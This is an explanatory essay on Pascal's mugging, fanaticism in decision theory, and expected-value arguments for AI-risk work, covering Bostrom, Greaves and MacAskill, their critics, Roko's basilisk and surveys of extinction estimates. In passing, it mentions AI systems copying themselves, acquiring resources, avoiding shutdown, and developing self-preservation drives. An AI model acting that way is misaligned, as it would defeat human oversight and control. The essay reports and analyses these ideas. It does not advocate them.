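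Someone with the utility function *x* / (*x* + 100) would choose timidly. They would accept the first five trades, which lead to a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, and refuse the sixth, because the additional 900,000 years do not make up for the extra 0.1% risk. Many people would be content with that. In *Summary*, Francis gives more familiar examples of the two extremes. Staying at home without toilet paper to avoid any risk of being run over would be timid, and borrowing from a violent loan shark to celebrate a lottery win before the draw would be reckless.

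Timidity looks worse when the payoff is other people's lives. Suppose a mechanism has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify it so that it saves 10,000 instead, except that in 1% of the cases where it would have worked, it saves only 999. That is clearly an improvement. She then offers to raise the larger number to 100,000 and lower the smaller one to 998, which is better again. After 1,000 such changes, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change seems right, but a timid theory has to reject some series of this kind, because it holds that no increase in the number saved can make up for some small fall in the probability.

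Recklessness has its own problems, as the St Petersburg game shows. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8), so the total is infinite. But every actual prize is finite, so whatever you win, you should wish you could give it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory, even one that does not use expected utility, allows a gamble of this kind unless it gives up another very plausible principle. The principle is that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

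Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of a long enough happy life is better than a sure century, the same tiny chance of an endless happy life must be better still. A reckless person will therefore prefer any positive chance of heaven to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that someone who is unsure which theory of value is correct, and responds by maximising expected utility, must act recklessly if they give recklessness any credence.

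The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responded to the paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) by arguing that people may put decision theory aside when it gives bad results. Humans managed without it for most of their history. Schwitzgebel's view describes well how most of us would treat the mugger, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether a new argument is another mugging or sound but unwelcome advice. A person who drops the theory whenever its conclusion is unpleasant will never have to act on either.

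### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson decided that fanaticism was the least bad option. His best-known argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, whose history archaeologists still know little about. A person who rejects fanaticism may think a certain long shot is no better than a safe option. Their choice can't affect the ancient past. But if they are uncertain enough about how much happiness and suffering the people of the Indus Valley experienced, adding that past to both options makes some long shots of this kind stochastically dominant. This means the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total of happiness minus suffering, and more likely to reach some totals. Almost all philosophers accept that a dominant option is better, so the person should take the long shot.

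Now suppose that you could spend years studying the Indus Valley and learn exactly what happened. Whatever you found, the value of the past would be a fixed amount added to both options, and you would go back to thinking that the long shot was no better. Wilkinson considers it absurd to favour the long shot today when you know that any possible discovery would change your mind, and he thinks accepting fanaticism is less strange.

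Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the principle behind this argument rules fanaticism out. The principle is that if you would judge one option no better than another whatever you learned, you should judge it no better now. But fanaticism allows gambles, like the St Petersburg game, that are better than any of their own prizes. Suppose there are two separate games like this, one with slightly larger prizes. Before anyone plays, the one with larger prizes is better. Once you learn its prize, whatever it is, you have something finite, which is no better than the other game, still unplayed. So the principle implies that the game with larger prizes was never better, which is false. Wilkinson's premises therefore cannot all be true, and his argument fails.

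Russell finds a similar problem in Beckstead and Thomas's argument about remote galaxies, which assumes that things we cannot affect should never change which of our options is better. He considers a St Petersburg lottery, W, that creates happy lives instead of paying prizes. X and Y are lotteries with the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in every outcome, so W is better than either. If distant events make no difference, running W both here and in another galaxy must be better than running X here and Y there. Russell then links the lotteries with a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice W's number. If it lands tails, they swap. Together, X and Y then always create twice as many lives as W, which is the same total as two copies of W, even though the two copies were supposed to be better.

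Both principles can be restricted to avoid these contradictions. The restricted versions support fanaticism again, but Russell sees less reason to believe them than the simple versions. He thinks that every consistent view is strange and that confidence in any of them would be premature, and he does not claim that fanaticism is false. But his results weaken the usual case for fanaticism, which is that it follows from a few simple and attractive principles. A bounded utility function can satisfy several of those principles without restriction, but it brings back the odd behaviour near the ceiling.

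Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, uses less theory, proposing that stochastic dominance might be the only rule a rational person has to follow. On its own, the rule is weak. It doesn't favour a 50% chance of saving three people over saving one for certain, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one. But we are very uncertain how much good and bad the rest of the world contains, and adding enough of that uncertainty to both options can make the gamble dominant, as in the Indus Valley. Tarsney shows that this makes many ordinary gambles compulsory, but not those that depend on sufficiently tiny probabilities. The rule allows someone to refuse the mugger, though Russell points out that it also allows them to pay him.

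### Coughs, engines and other ordinary precautions

Russell's paper begins with Kayla, who has a slight cough during the Covid-19 pandemic and stays away from her mother's birthday party to protect her grandfather. She knows the cough is probably an allergy and that she is probably disappointing her mother for nothing. Suppose the chance that she has Covid is 1 in 50, the chance that she would pass it on to her grandfather is 1 in 5, and the chance that it would then kill him is 1 in 20. The chance that going to the party would kill him is therefore 1 in 5,000.

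Kayla doesn't need to decide whether fanaticism is true. One life is far below any plausible ceiling on utility. Hanson's penalty hardly applies to her, because she would affect one person, not a whole universe. Nobody has reason to suppose that her grandfather is equally likely to die because she stayed at home, so the possibilities do not cancel out. Monton's threshold is hundreds of billions of times lower than her risk.

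Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, however, would barely allow Kayla to stay at home. If vaccination cut her grandfather's risk of dying from an infection to 1 in 100, the overall chance would fall to 1 in 25,000 and she would have to ignore it. An airline could also do without the second engine, since the chance of an engine failure on any one flight is below the threshold. A threshold that high protects people from muggers, but it also rules out precautions that almost everyone thinks wise. Anyone who wants to dismiss a danger as too improbable should therefore state their threshold and check which familiar safety measures it would rule out.

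The same examples give little support to fanatical gambles. Kayla's decision, like the homeowner's insurance, would be wrong if the risk were far smaller. Anyone who cites seat belts and spare engines to defend gambling on a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ people has to explain why advice that holds at 1 in 5,000 should still hold at such a small probability. To explain that, they have to take a side in Beckstead and Thomas's paradox.

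## AI risk and the value of a vast future, 2003 to 2022

In 2009 Nick Bostrom wrote about a fictional mugger who takes Pascal's wallet, and in 2013 he published a serious argument with numbers just as extreme. He calculated that a tiny reduction in the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, would be worth more than saving a billion lives. The value is so large because it counts everyone who might live if humanity survives for millions of years or spreads to other stars. Some people who wanted more work on AI safety used arguments like this, and their critics soon brought up Pascal.

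### How many people might live

Bostrom first counted future lives in his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, to measure what we lose by delaying space settlement. If the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has 10¹³ stars and each could support 10 billion people, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. We would then lose about 10¹⁴ potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

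Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. A delay might last years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million is 1% of a billion.

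In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defended a rule he called "maxipok", that we should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He supported it with two calculations. In the first, he ignored space travel and digital minds, and assumed that the Earth will support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. In the second, he used an estimate of 10⁵² lives for a civilisation with mature technology, and gave the estimate only a 1% chance of being correct.

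| | Earth only | Mature technology |
|---|---|---|
| Future lives | 10¹⁶ | 10⁵² |
| Chance that the estimate is correct | taken as given | 1% |
| Cut in existential risk | a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) | a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) |
| Expected lives saved | 10⁸ | 10³⁰ |

Bostrom described the second result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. A reader asked about this on the EA Forum, in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another confirmed that the calculation gives 10³⁰. Bostrom had understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The mistake did not affect his conclusion, whereas an insurer who misjudged a risk by that much could not stay in business.

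The conclusion would also hold under almost any doubt about the vast future. The chance that 10⁵² people will live would have to fall from 1% to below 10⁻²³ before saving a billion people for certain became the better choice. The argument fails without that future, because a cut of 10⁻²⁰ in the risk of extinction saves, on average, less than a billionth of one life among the 8 billion people alive today.

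Unlike the mugger, who can promise any number of happy days, Bostrom can count only as many people as the number of stars and their energy output allow. But this limit is loose. His two estimates differ by 36 orders of magnitude, so an advocate who faces doubts about one scenario can usually find a bigger one.

### The case for strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill gave the argument its most careful form. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important choices today. Greaves and MacAskill answer the objection that the effects of our actions fade or become unpredictable over time by pointing to states of the world that tend to last once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is a world controlled by a superintelligent AI, which could copy itself indefinitely and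 need never die. If we can change the probability of entering such a state, the effects of our choice may last as long as the state does.

They compare spending on the far future with mosquito nets, which save about one life for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴, but they also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. Their estimates of lives saved per $100 are as follows.

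| Spending | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining 10 km asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Mosquito nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The spending would then lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. Each $100 is a ten-millionth of the budget, so it buys at least a one in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe. With 10¹⁴ future people, that saves at least 100 lives in expectation.

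With the smallest future, only AI spending beats mosquito nets, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. If $1 billion prevented 0.0001% of AI catastrophes instead of 1%, the estimate would fall from 100 lives per $100 to 0.01, and the nets would save more. They also consider more pessimistic assumptions, which give 0.001 lives per $100, and call that combination unreasonable, though they admit the issue is contentious. Relying less on a vast future therefore means relying more on an informed guess about the chance of making a difference.

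The figure of 10²⁴ has the opposite weakness, because a tiny chance of one enormous future can account for all of it. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that humans spread across the Milky Way could number 10³⁶ over the galaxy's useful life. A credence of one in a trillion in that outcome would alone give an expected 10²⁴ people. Greaves and MacAskill include the smaller figures because they sympathise with readers who distrust arguments driven by tiny credences in speculative scenarios.

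### Helmets, seat belts and fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. In a summary of their work, Francis explains that it may seem fanatical to spend $1 billion on a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe when the money could almost certainly help many people if spent elsewhere. If saving a life with mosquito nets costs $4,000, the same money would save about 250,000 people.

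They reply first that the alternatives to fanaticism are also unattractive, as Beckstead and Thomas had shown. Second, they argue that a society's chance of making a difference is not especially small. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They estimate that the chance of $1 billion preventing an AI catastrophe is ten times higher than that risk.

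They concede that this second reply works less well for individuals. In their example, a donor gives $10,000 to a programme that cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, and they estimate that the donation itself cuts it by one in ten billion. That is correct if the programme costs $1 billion, but at the $10 billion they mention, the figure would be one in 100 billion. Their nearest everyday comparison is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason. They tentatively conclude that we should trust our intuitions about societies and distrust those about very small probabilities.

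The comparison with helmets includes the chance of making a difference but not the chance of a vast future. Suppose the expected 10²⁴ people come from a 0.1% chance of settling the Solar System, which could hold 10²⁷ people over its lifetime. The chance that $1 billion prevents a catastrophe and survival then leads to this future is 1 in 100 million. If the expected 10²⁴ people instead come from a one in a trillion chance of filling the Milky Way, the joint chance is 10⁻¹⁷. The first figure is a hundredth of Lewis's cautious threshold of one in a million, and the second is far lower than the chance that any ordinary precaution makes a difference.

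The estimate of 10¹⁴ people largely escapes this objection because it assumes that humanity will stay on Earth and last about a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species. Greaves and MacAskill's best answer to the charge of fanaticism is therefore the version of their AI example that uses this estimate, their smallest, though it still depends on their guess about what $1 billion can achieve.

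### What the critics were criticising

Much of the early argument concerned the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Writing for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky agreed that AI brought "enormous risks and upsides" but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute's arguments were wrong and poorly made, and that its work might increase the danger.

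Some supporters answered that even a small chance that the institute was right justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected that argument. He reported that the institute's own representatives did not make it and thought people should support the institute only if its arguments were strong and it operated effectively. Karnofsky (2016) had become much more concerned about AI by then, but still recalled that most supporters he met had argued that "even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity".

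He therefore criticised the supporters' argument for being close to Pascal's mugging, and the institute for giving too little evidence that it could help. His worry that the institute might do harm is a more serious problem for any argument from huge stakes. If a donation is slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, counting 10⁵² future people makes the donation astronomically bad. A donor can't tell from the size of the future which of the two is more likely.

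In 2012 the computer scientist Nick Szabo warned about "Pascal's scams". He argued that a lottery ticket has a low probability of winning because someone designed the lottery that way, whereas a low probability given to a speculative catastrophe usually reflects how little we know. He also denied that sceptics must either disprove a quasi-plausible story or pay. He was right that the probability of a speculative catastrophe is less reliable than a lottery's odds. But poor information can make an estimate too low as well as too high, so it is often a reason to investigate.

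In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism at Google and reported for Vox on what he heard about AI. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints part of his article. People told him that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10⁵² future lives were at stake. "You could use this logic to defend just about anything", he objected, and he gave an example much like Pascal's mugging, in which a wizard offers to save humanity with a spell in return for $10.

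Matthews also asked how many zeros belonged in the probability. A donation might cut the risk of doom by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ expected lives, or by 10⁻⁶⁵, which would save a ten-trillionth of one life. He argued that nobody can tell such probabilities apart, yet the advice depends on which is correct. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, quoted this passage in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He agreed that Matthews had found a weak argument but objected to the way Matthews chose his numbers. Someone who believes a probability of 10⁻⁶⁵ is more certain that the donation will fail than anyone is about almost any fact of daily life, so the figure isn't a modest admission of ignorance.

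In another Slate Star Codex post from the same year, Alexander pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times more for one fight than the world had ever spent on AI risk. He asked how anyone could accept that humanity was heading for disaster and still think it wasteful to look for a solution. This is a good argument for a small research budget, because even a modest chance of success can justify a low cost, and early research may show whether a larger budget would help. The argument doesn't show that any particular charity deserves the money.

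Other critics disputed the danger itself. In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) granted that superintelligent machines might be dangerous but thought many other risks this century were more probable and more pressing. In a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski listed the premises behind the fear of AI and attacked them one at a time. For example, he doubted that greater intelligence guarantees control, since even Stephen Hawking might have struggled to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. He also compared belief in superintelligence to a religion and thought telling young programmers they might save trillions of future people encouraged grandiosity. But his main objection was that the evidence for the premises was weak.

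Each added premise can lower the probability of a conclusion, but it takes a very long chain to make that probability Pascalian. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 33% chance. At 10% a step, its chance is 1 in 100,000, and it takes twenty such steps to reach 10⁻²⁰. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a later survey of the sceptics, rejects the objection because AI is already harmful. That is a poor answer, because harm from today's systems does not establish each step of an argument about extinction.

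None of these critics needed to refute Pascal's wager in the strict sense, because nobody was offering an infinite reward.

### "We mean about 10%"

Yudkowsky had already rejected the argument that Matthews heard. In his 2013 essay on Pascal's mugging, he said he did not defend work on existential risk by multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes. He argued that if a project had only a tiny chance of affecting the world's fate, there should be another with a larger chance of doing equally great good, and people should work on that instead. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* complained that MIRI had thoroughly disowned the mugging argument years before Matthews used it to challenge donations to the institute.

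That complaint is fair as a defense of MIRI, but it doesn't show that Matthews invented his opponents, since Karnofsky had met people who argued the same way. Yudkowsky's rule also assumes that some projects have a reasonable chance of success. A government or a large research field may have such projects, while a donor with $100 may find nothing better than a one-in-a-trillion chance.

Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* gives what it calls the standard resolution. People who hear "very small probability" may think of 1%, but the mugger's probabilities are more like 1 divided by 3↑↑↑3. Ordinary expected-value reasoning works well at 1%, and the chance of reducing the risk from AI is supposed to be closer to 1% than to the mugger's odds. This argument is convincing for the AI safety field as a whole, but much less so for one additional researcher.

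Other defenders gave a figure for the chance of catastrophe. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. The mathematician Häggström (2021) roughly agreed with Ord in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He was responding to the suggestion that a superintelligent machine would discover moral truth and act on it. He thought this possible but unlikely, so he concluded that the risk was still above zero. Worried that readers would take "nonzero" to mean "very small", he added in a note that he was "not in the business of making Pascal's Wager-type arguments", which he would not need if the risk is 10%.

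Still, a 10% chance of catastrophe does not strengthen an argument that depends on 10⁵² future people. Bostrom's second calculation multiplies a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk by the value of a future that probably won't happen, and the result is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 50%. An advocate who relies on the 10% has to show that the proposed work would remove a useful share of it, and should check whether the case still holds with a much smaller future.

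One of Brennan's commenters went further, arguing that a high risk of extinction makes the comparison with Pascal more apt because humanity is less likely to reach the vast future. How much this matters depends on whether the danger continues. Suppose 10 billion people live in each century and the risk of extinction never changes.

| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | Expected future lives |
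|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90 billion |
| 1% | 99 | about 1 trillion |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 | about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) |

Even Greaves and MacAskill's smallest future therefore requires an average risk of about 0.01% a century, a thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for AI alone this century. Bostrom's billion years would be even harder to reach, since at a risk of one in a million per century, humanity would have less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving that long. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people have inflated the value of preventing a catastrophe, partly through their treatment of cumulative risk.

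The commenter's point is weaker if the danger is temporary. Ord believes that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and could become much safer afterwards. If the risk is 10% this century and almost nothing later, the expected future shrinks by only a tenth. The value of preventing a catastrophe this century depends on what happens to the survivors, so it is then the same as it would be if the present risk were 1%. An advocate who cites a high present risk and a vast future therefore needs a reason to expect the danger to pass.

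### The price of a pint

Balfour's dialogue, in which the stranger asks for a pint, takes its figures from research on existential risk. The stranger gives Pascal's descendant papers by Bostrom, Ord and Beckstead, and the two agree that ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could live on Earth over the next billion years. He then says that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. He adds that the brewery behind the descendant's beer also makes vaccines, and that it needs another £2 for its electricity bill before it can finish the only cure.

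Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. Together, these give a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of saving 10¹⁶ people, or ten expected lives for the price of a pint. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out before the billion years are over. He buys the pint after the mugger divides the expected benefit by 100, which still leaves a tenth of a life. The mugger says this is 200 days, but by his own count of 20,000 days in a life it is 2,000.

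This mugger has less freedom than Bostrom's, because the published estimates fix the stakes. At $4,000 a life, £2 spent on mosquito nets would save a little under a thousandth of a life. If Pascal had cut his original credence a thousandfold, the pint would still have been worth a hundredth of a life. A second thousandfold cut would have reduced that to a hundred-thousandth, less than the nets would save, and he could have refused. The mugger would then have had to raise his promise by switching from the papers about the Earth to one about the Milky Way.

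In the second half of the dialogue, Pascal learns that he still faces the mugger's problem after the stranger has left, because every act has some minute chance of affecting human survival. If he drives to one shop, he might hit an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies, just as implausibly, that going to the other shop would be dangerous too, because its bright orange packaging might leave a future leader in a worse temper. He hopes that such possibilities will cancel out.

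The mugger gives the familiar reply that the possible good and bad effects need not cancel exactly, so Pascal must still choose where to buy his groceries by considering the fate of humanity. In response to *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, strong longtermists might say that Pascal has no evidence about which shop is safer, while researchers have some evidence about which AI systems are safer. That distinction is sound, but it justifies AI research by the evidence and not by the vastness of the future, which would make the choice of shop just as important.

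### Delay and the case for speed

The value of a vast future can be used to argue for building AI faster. The EA Forum's entry *astronomical waste* observes that people now often use Bostrom's phrase for the value that extinction would destroy, although he coined it for the value lost through delay. Someone who believes that advanced AI will help us settle the galaxy could argue that a one-day pause would lose more lives than have ever existed. At Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁴ potential lives lost per second of delay, the loss would be about 10¹⁹ lives.

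Bostrom's answer, that safety matters more than speed, depends on how much a delay reduces the risk. If the future will last a billion years and produce value at a steady rate, a one-year delay is worth accepting if it cuts existential risk by more than one in a billion. Any measure that really works should easily meet that threshold. But the famous cut of 10⁻²⁰ would justify a delay of only a third of a millisecond, or about three seconds if the future lasts ten trillion years.

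The calculation that makes a tiny cut in risk worth more than a billion lives also makes it worth less than a few seconds of progress. Nobody can know that a safety project with so small a benefit won't delay progress by that long. Advocates of speed have the same difficulty. Developing AI faster might help cure a plague or deflect an asteroid sooner, but it might also leave less time to find a dangerous fault. To decide between caution and speed, we have to estimate how much each changes the risk, and the estimates have to be large enough to tell apart.

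### Roko's basilisk

One argument about AI does have an entirely Pascalian form. In July 2010 Roko Mijic suggested on LessWrong that a future superintelligence, although otherwise kind, might punish people who had known it could exist and had not worked to create it. The threat would give them a reason to help now. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years. This made the argument famous as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

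If the punishment never ends, the basilisk is Pascal's wager with a machine in place of God. If the punishment is finite but can be made as long as the argument requires, the basilisk is a Pascal's mugging, except that nobody has made the threat. The usual objections work well against both versions. A different AI might punish the people who helped, just as a rival god might reward atheists. Yudkowsky also argued that once the machine existed, it would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment, because people would already have either helped or not. A person who thinks AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity has no more reason than anyone else to obey the basilisk, and has a good reason not to rush to build AI.

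## Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe and the charge that they are groundless, 2022 to 2026

Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 was one philosopher's judgement. Since 2022, thousands of AI researchers and a smaller number of experienced forecasters have answered similar questions, and the typical answer has ranged from under 0.5% to 10%. People who deny that worries about AI are Pascalian usually cite figures like these, though some critics reply that nobody has any basis for them.

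### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covers the second round, which had 738 participants. Some of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%.

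AI Impacts put the same question to 1,321 researchers in 2023. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that adapted the question for its own audience. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported in the journal article on the 2023 survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

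AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, although the researchers had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median estimate had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

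The respondents are not a representative sample of the field. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and about one in ten replied. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the method look less robust than it is.

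The wording of the question may matter more than the sample. In 2023 AI Impacts asked another group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment resulting specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for all causes, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could bring about such an outcome and so can't be more probable than all of them together. The researchers' dates are just as unstable. In the latest round, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that every occupation would be automated only by 2098.

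The question covers permanent loss of power as well as extinction, so a median of 10% doesn't mean that the typical researcher sees a 10% chance of everyone dying. It also doesn't mean that researchers worry mostly about existential risk. In a different study of more than 4,000 of them, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named it as their main concern.

### Forecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a forecasting tournament between June and October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had unusually good records on short-term questions, and 80 experts on particular risks. They read one another's arguments and had months to revise their forecasts. Their median estimates for AI are below, alongside those from the AI Impacts surveys.

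| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
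| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion did little to close the gap. By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but it happened in 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimate less, but little reason to trust the specialists' higher one, because the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

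In a follow-up the institute published in 2024, people worried about AI and sceptics spent weeks trying to understand each other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best candidates was independent testers finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but participants expected even this to close only a small part of the gap.

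The institute still polls experts and forecasters and scores their predictions as the results come in. Bloomberg journalists, in a September 2026 article that also appeared in Greek on Insider.gr, considered these polls the best attempt they knew of to estimate the risk. They concluded that AI will probably not kill us all, but that the odds that it will are worryingly high.

Some larger percentages refer to much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Covid-19 exceeded both many times over. Other large percentages come from unusual groups. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean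 of 50.5%, before the speakers began, in answer to a question close to AI Impacts' own.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning to find out where the disagreement comes from. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to behave like an agent and develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

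Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the safety research. That may be so, but people who already fear AI have more reason to read it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Familiarity with one central concept correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The two clusters also overlap. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

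### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, saying that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton thought 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

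A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

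People tend to drop deadlines and conditions when they repeat such figures. The L.A. Times's own summary changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", and The Irish Times said the danger would come before the next football World Cup, in 2030. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years amounts to only about a 4% risk in the first four.

Repetition can also make a number look better supported than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models, when given the survey question, typically answered 10%. The models were probably repeating published polls from their training data. Likewise, a person who says 10% today may have taken the figure from Ord or an earlier survey.

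### One per cent is an everyday probability

Ozy Brennan's main argument doesn't depend on believing the higher estimates. Brennan suspects that a person whose colleagues are 99% sure of doom may come to think of 50% as moderate. AI researchers also know most about software, the area where AI has done best, so they may underestimate how hard the physical world will be for AI. If forced to guess, Brennan would put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 1%.

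But even a 1% chance is too large to be Pascalian. About one person in a hundred speaks Korean as a first language, and about the same share has coeliac disease. The household in the earlier fire insurance example faced a 1% risk, and the economist Charles Jones uses the same figure to calculate how much making AI safer is worth.

Brennan also compares AI with other new technologies. An engineer working on electric aircraft or malaria vaccines would be baffled to be asked whether the product might kill everyone on Earth. Engineers working on nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens would take the question seriously, and governments strictly control those technologies. Brennan concludes that real uncertainty about whether a technology could cause extinction is enough to justify strict regulation. Brennan compares people who want to wait for certainty with the companies that used scientific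 uncertainty to delay action on climate change.

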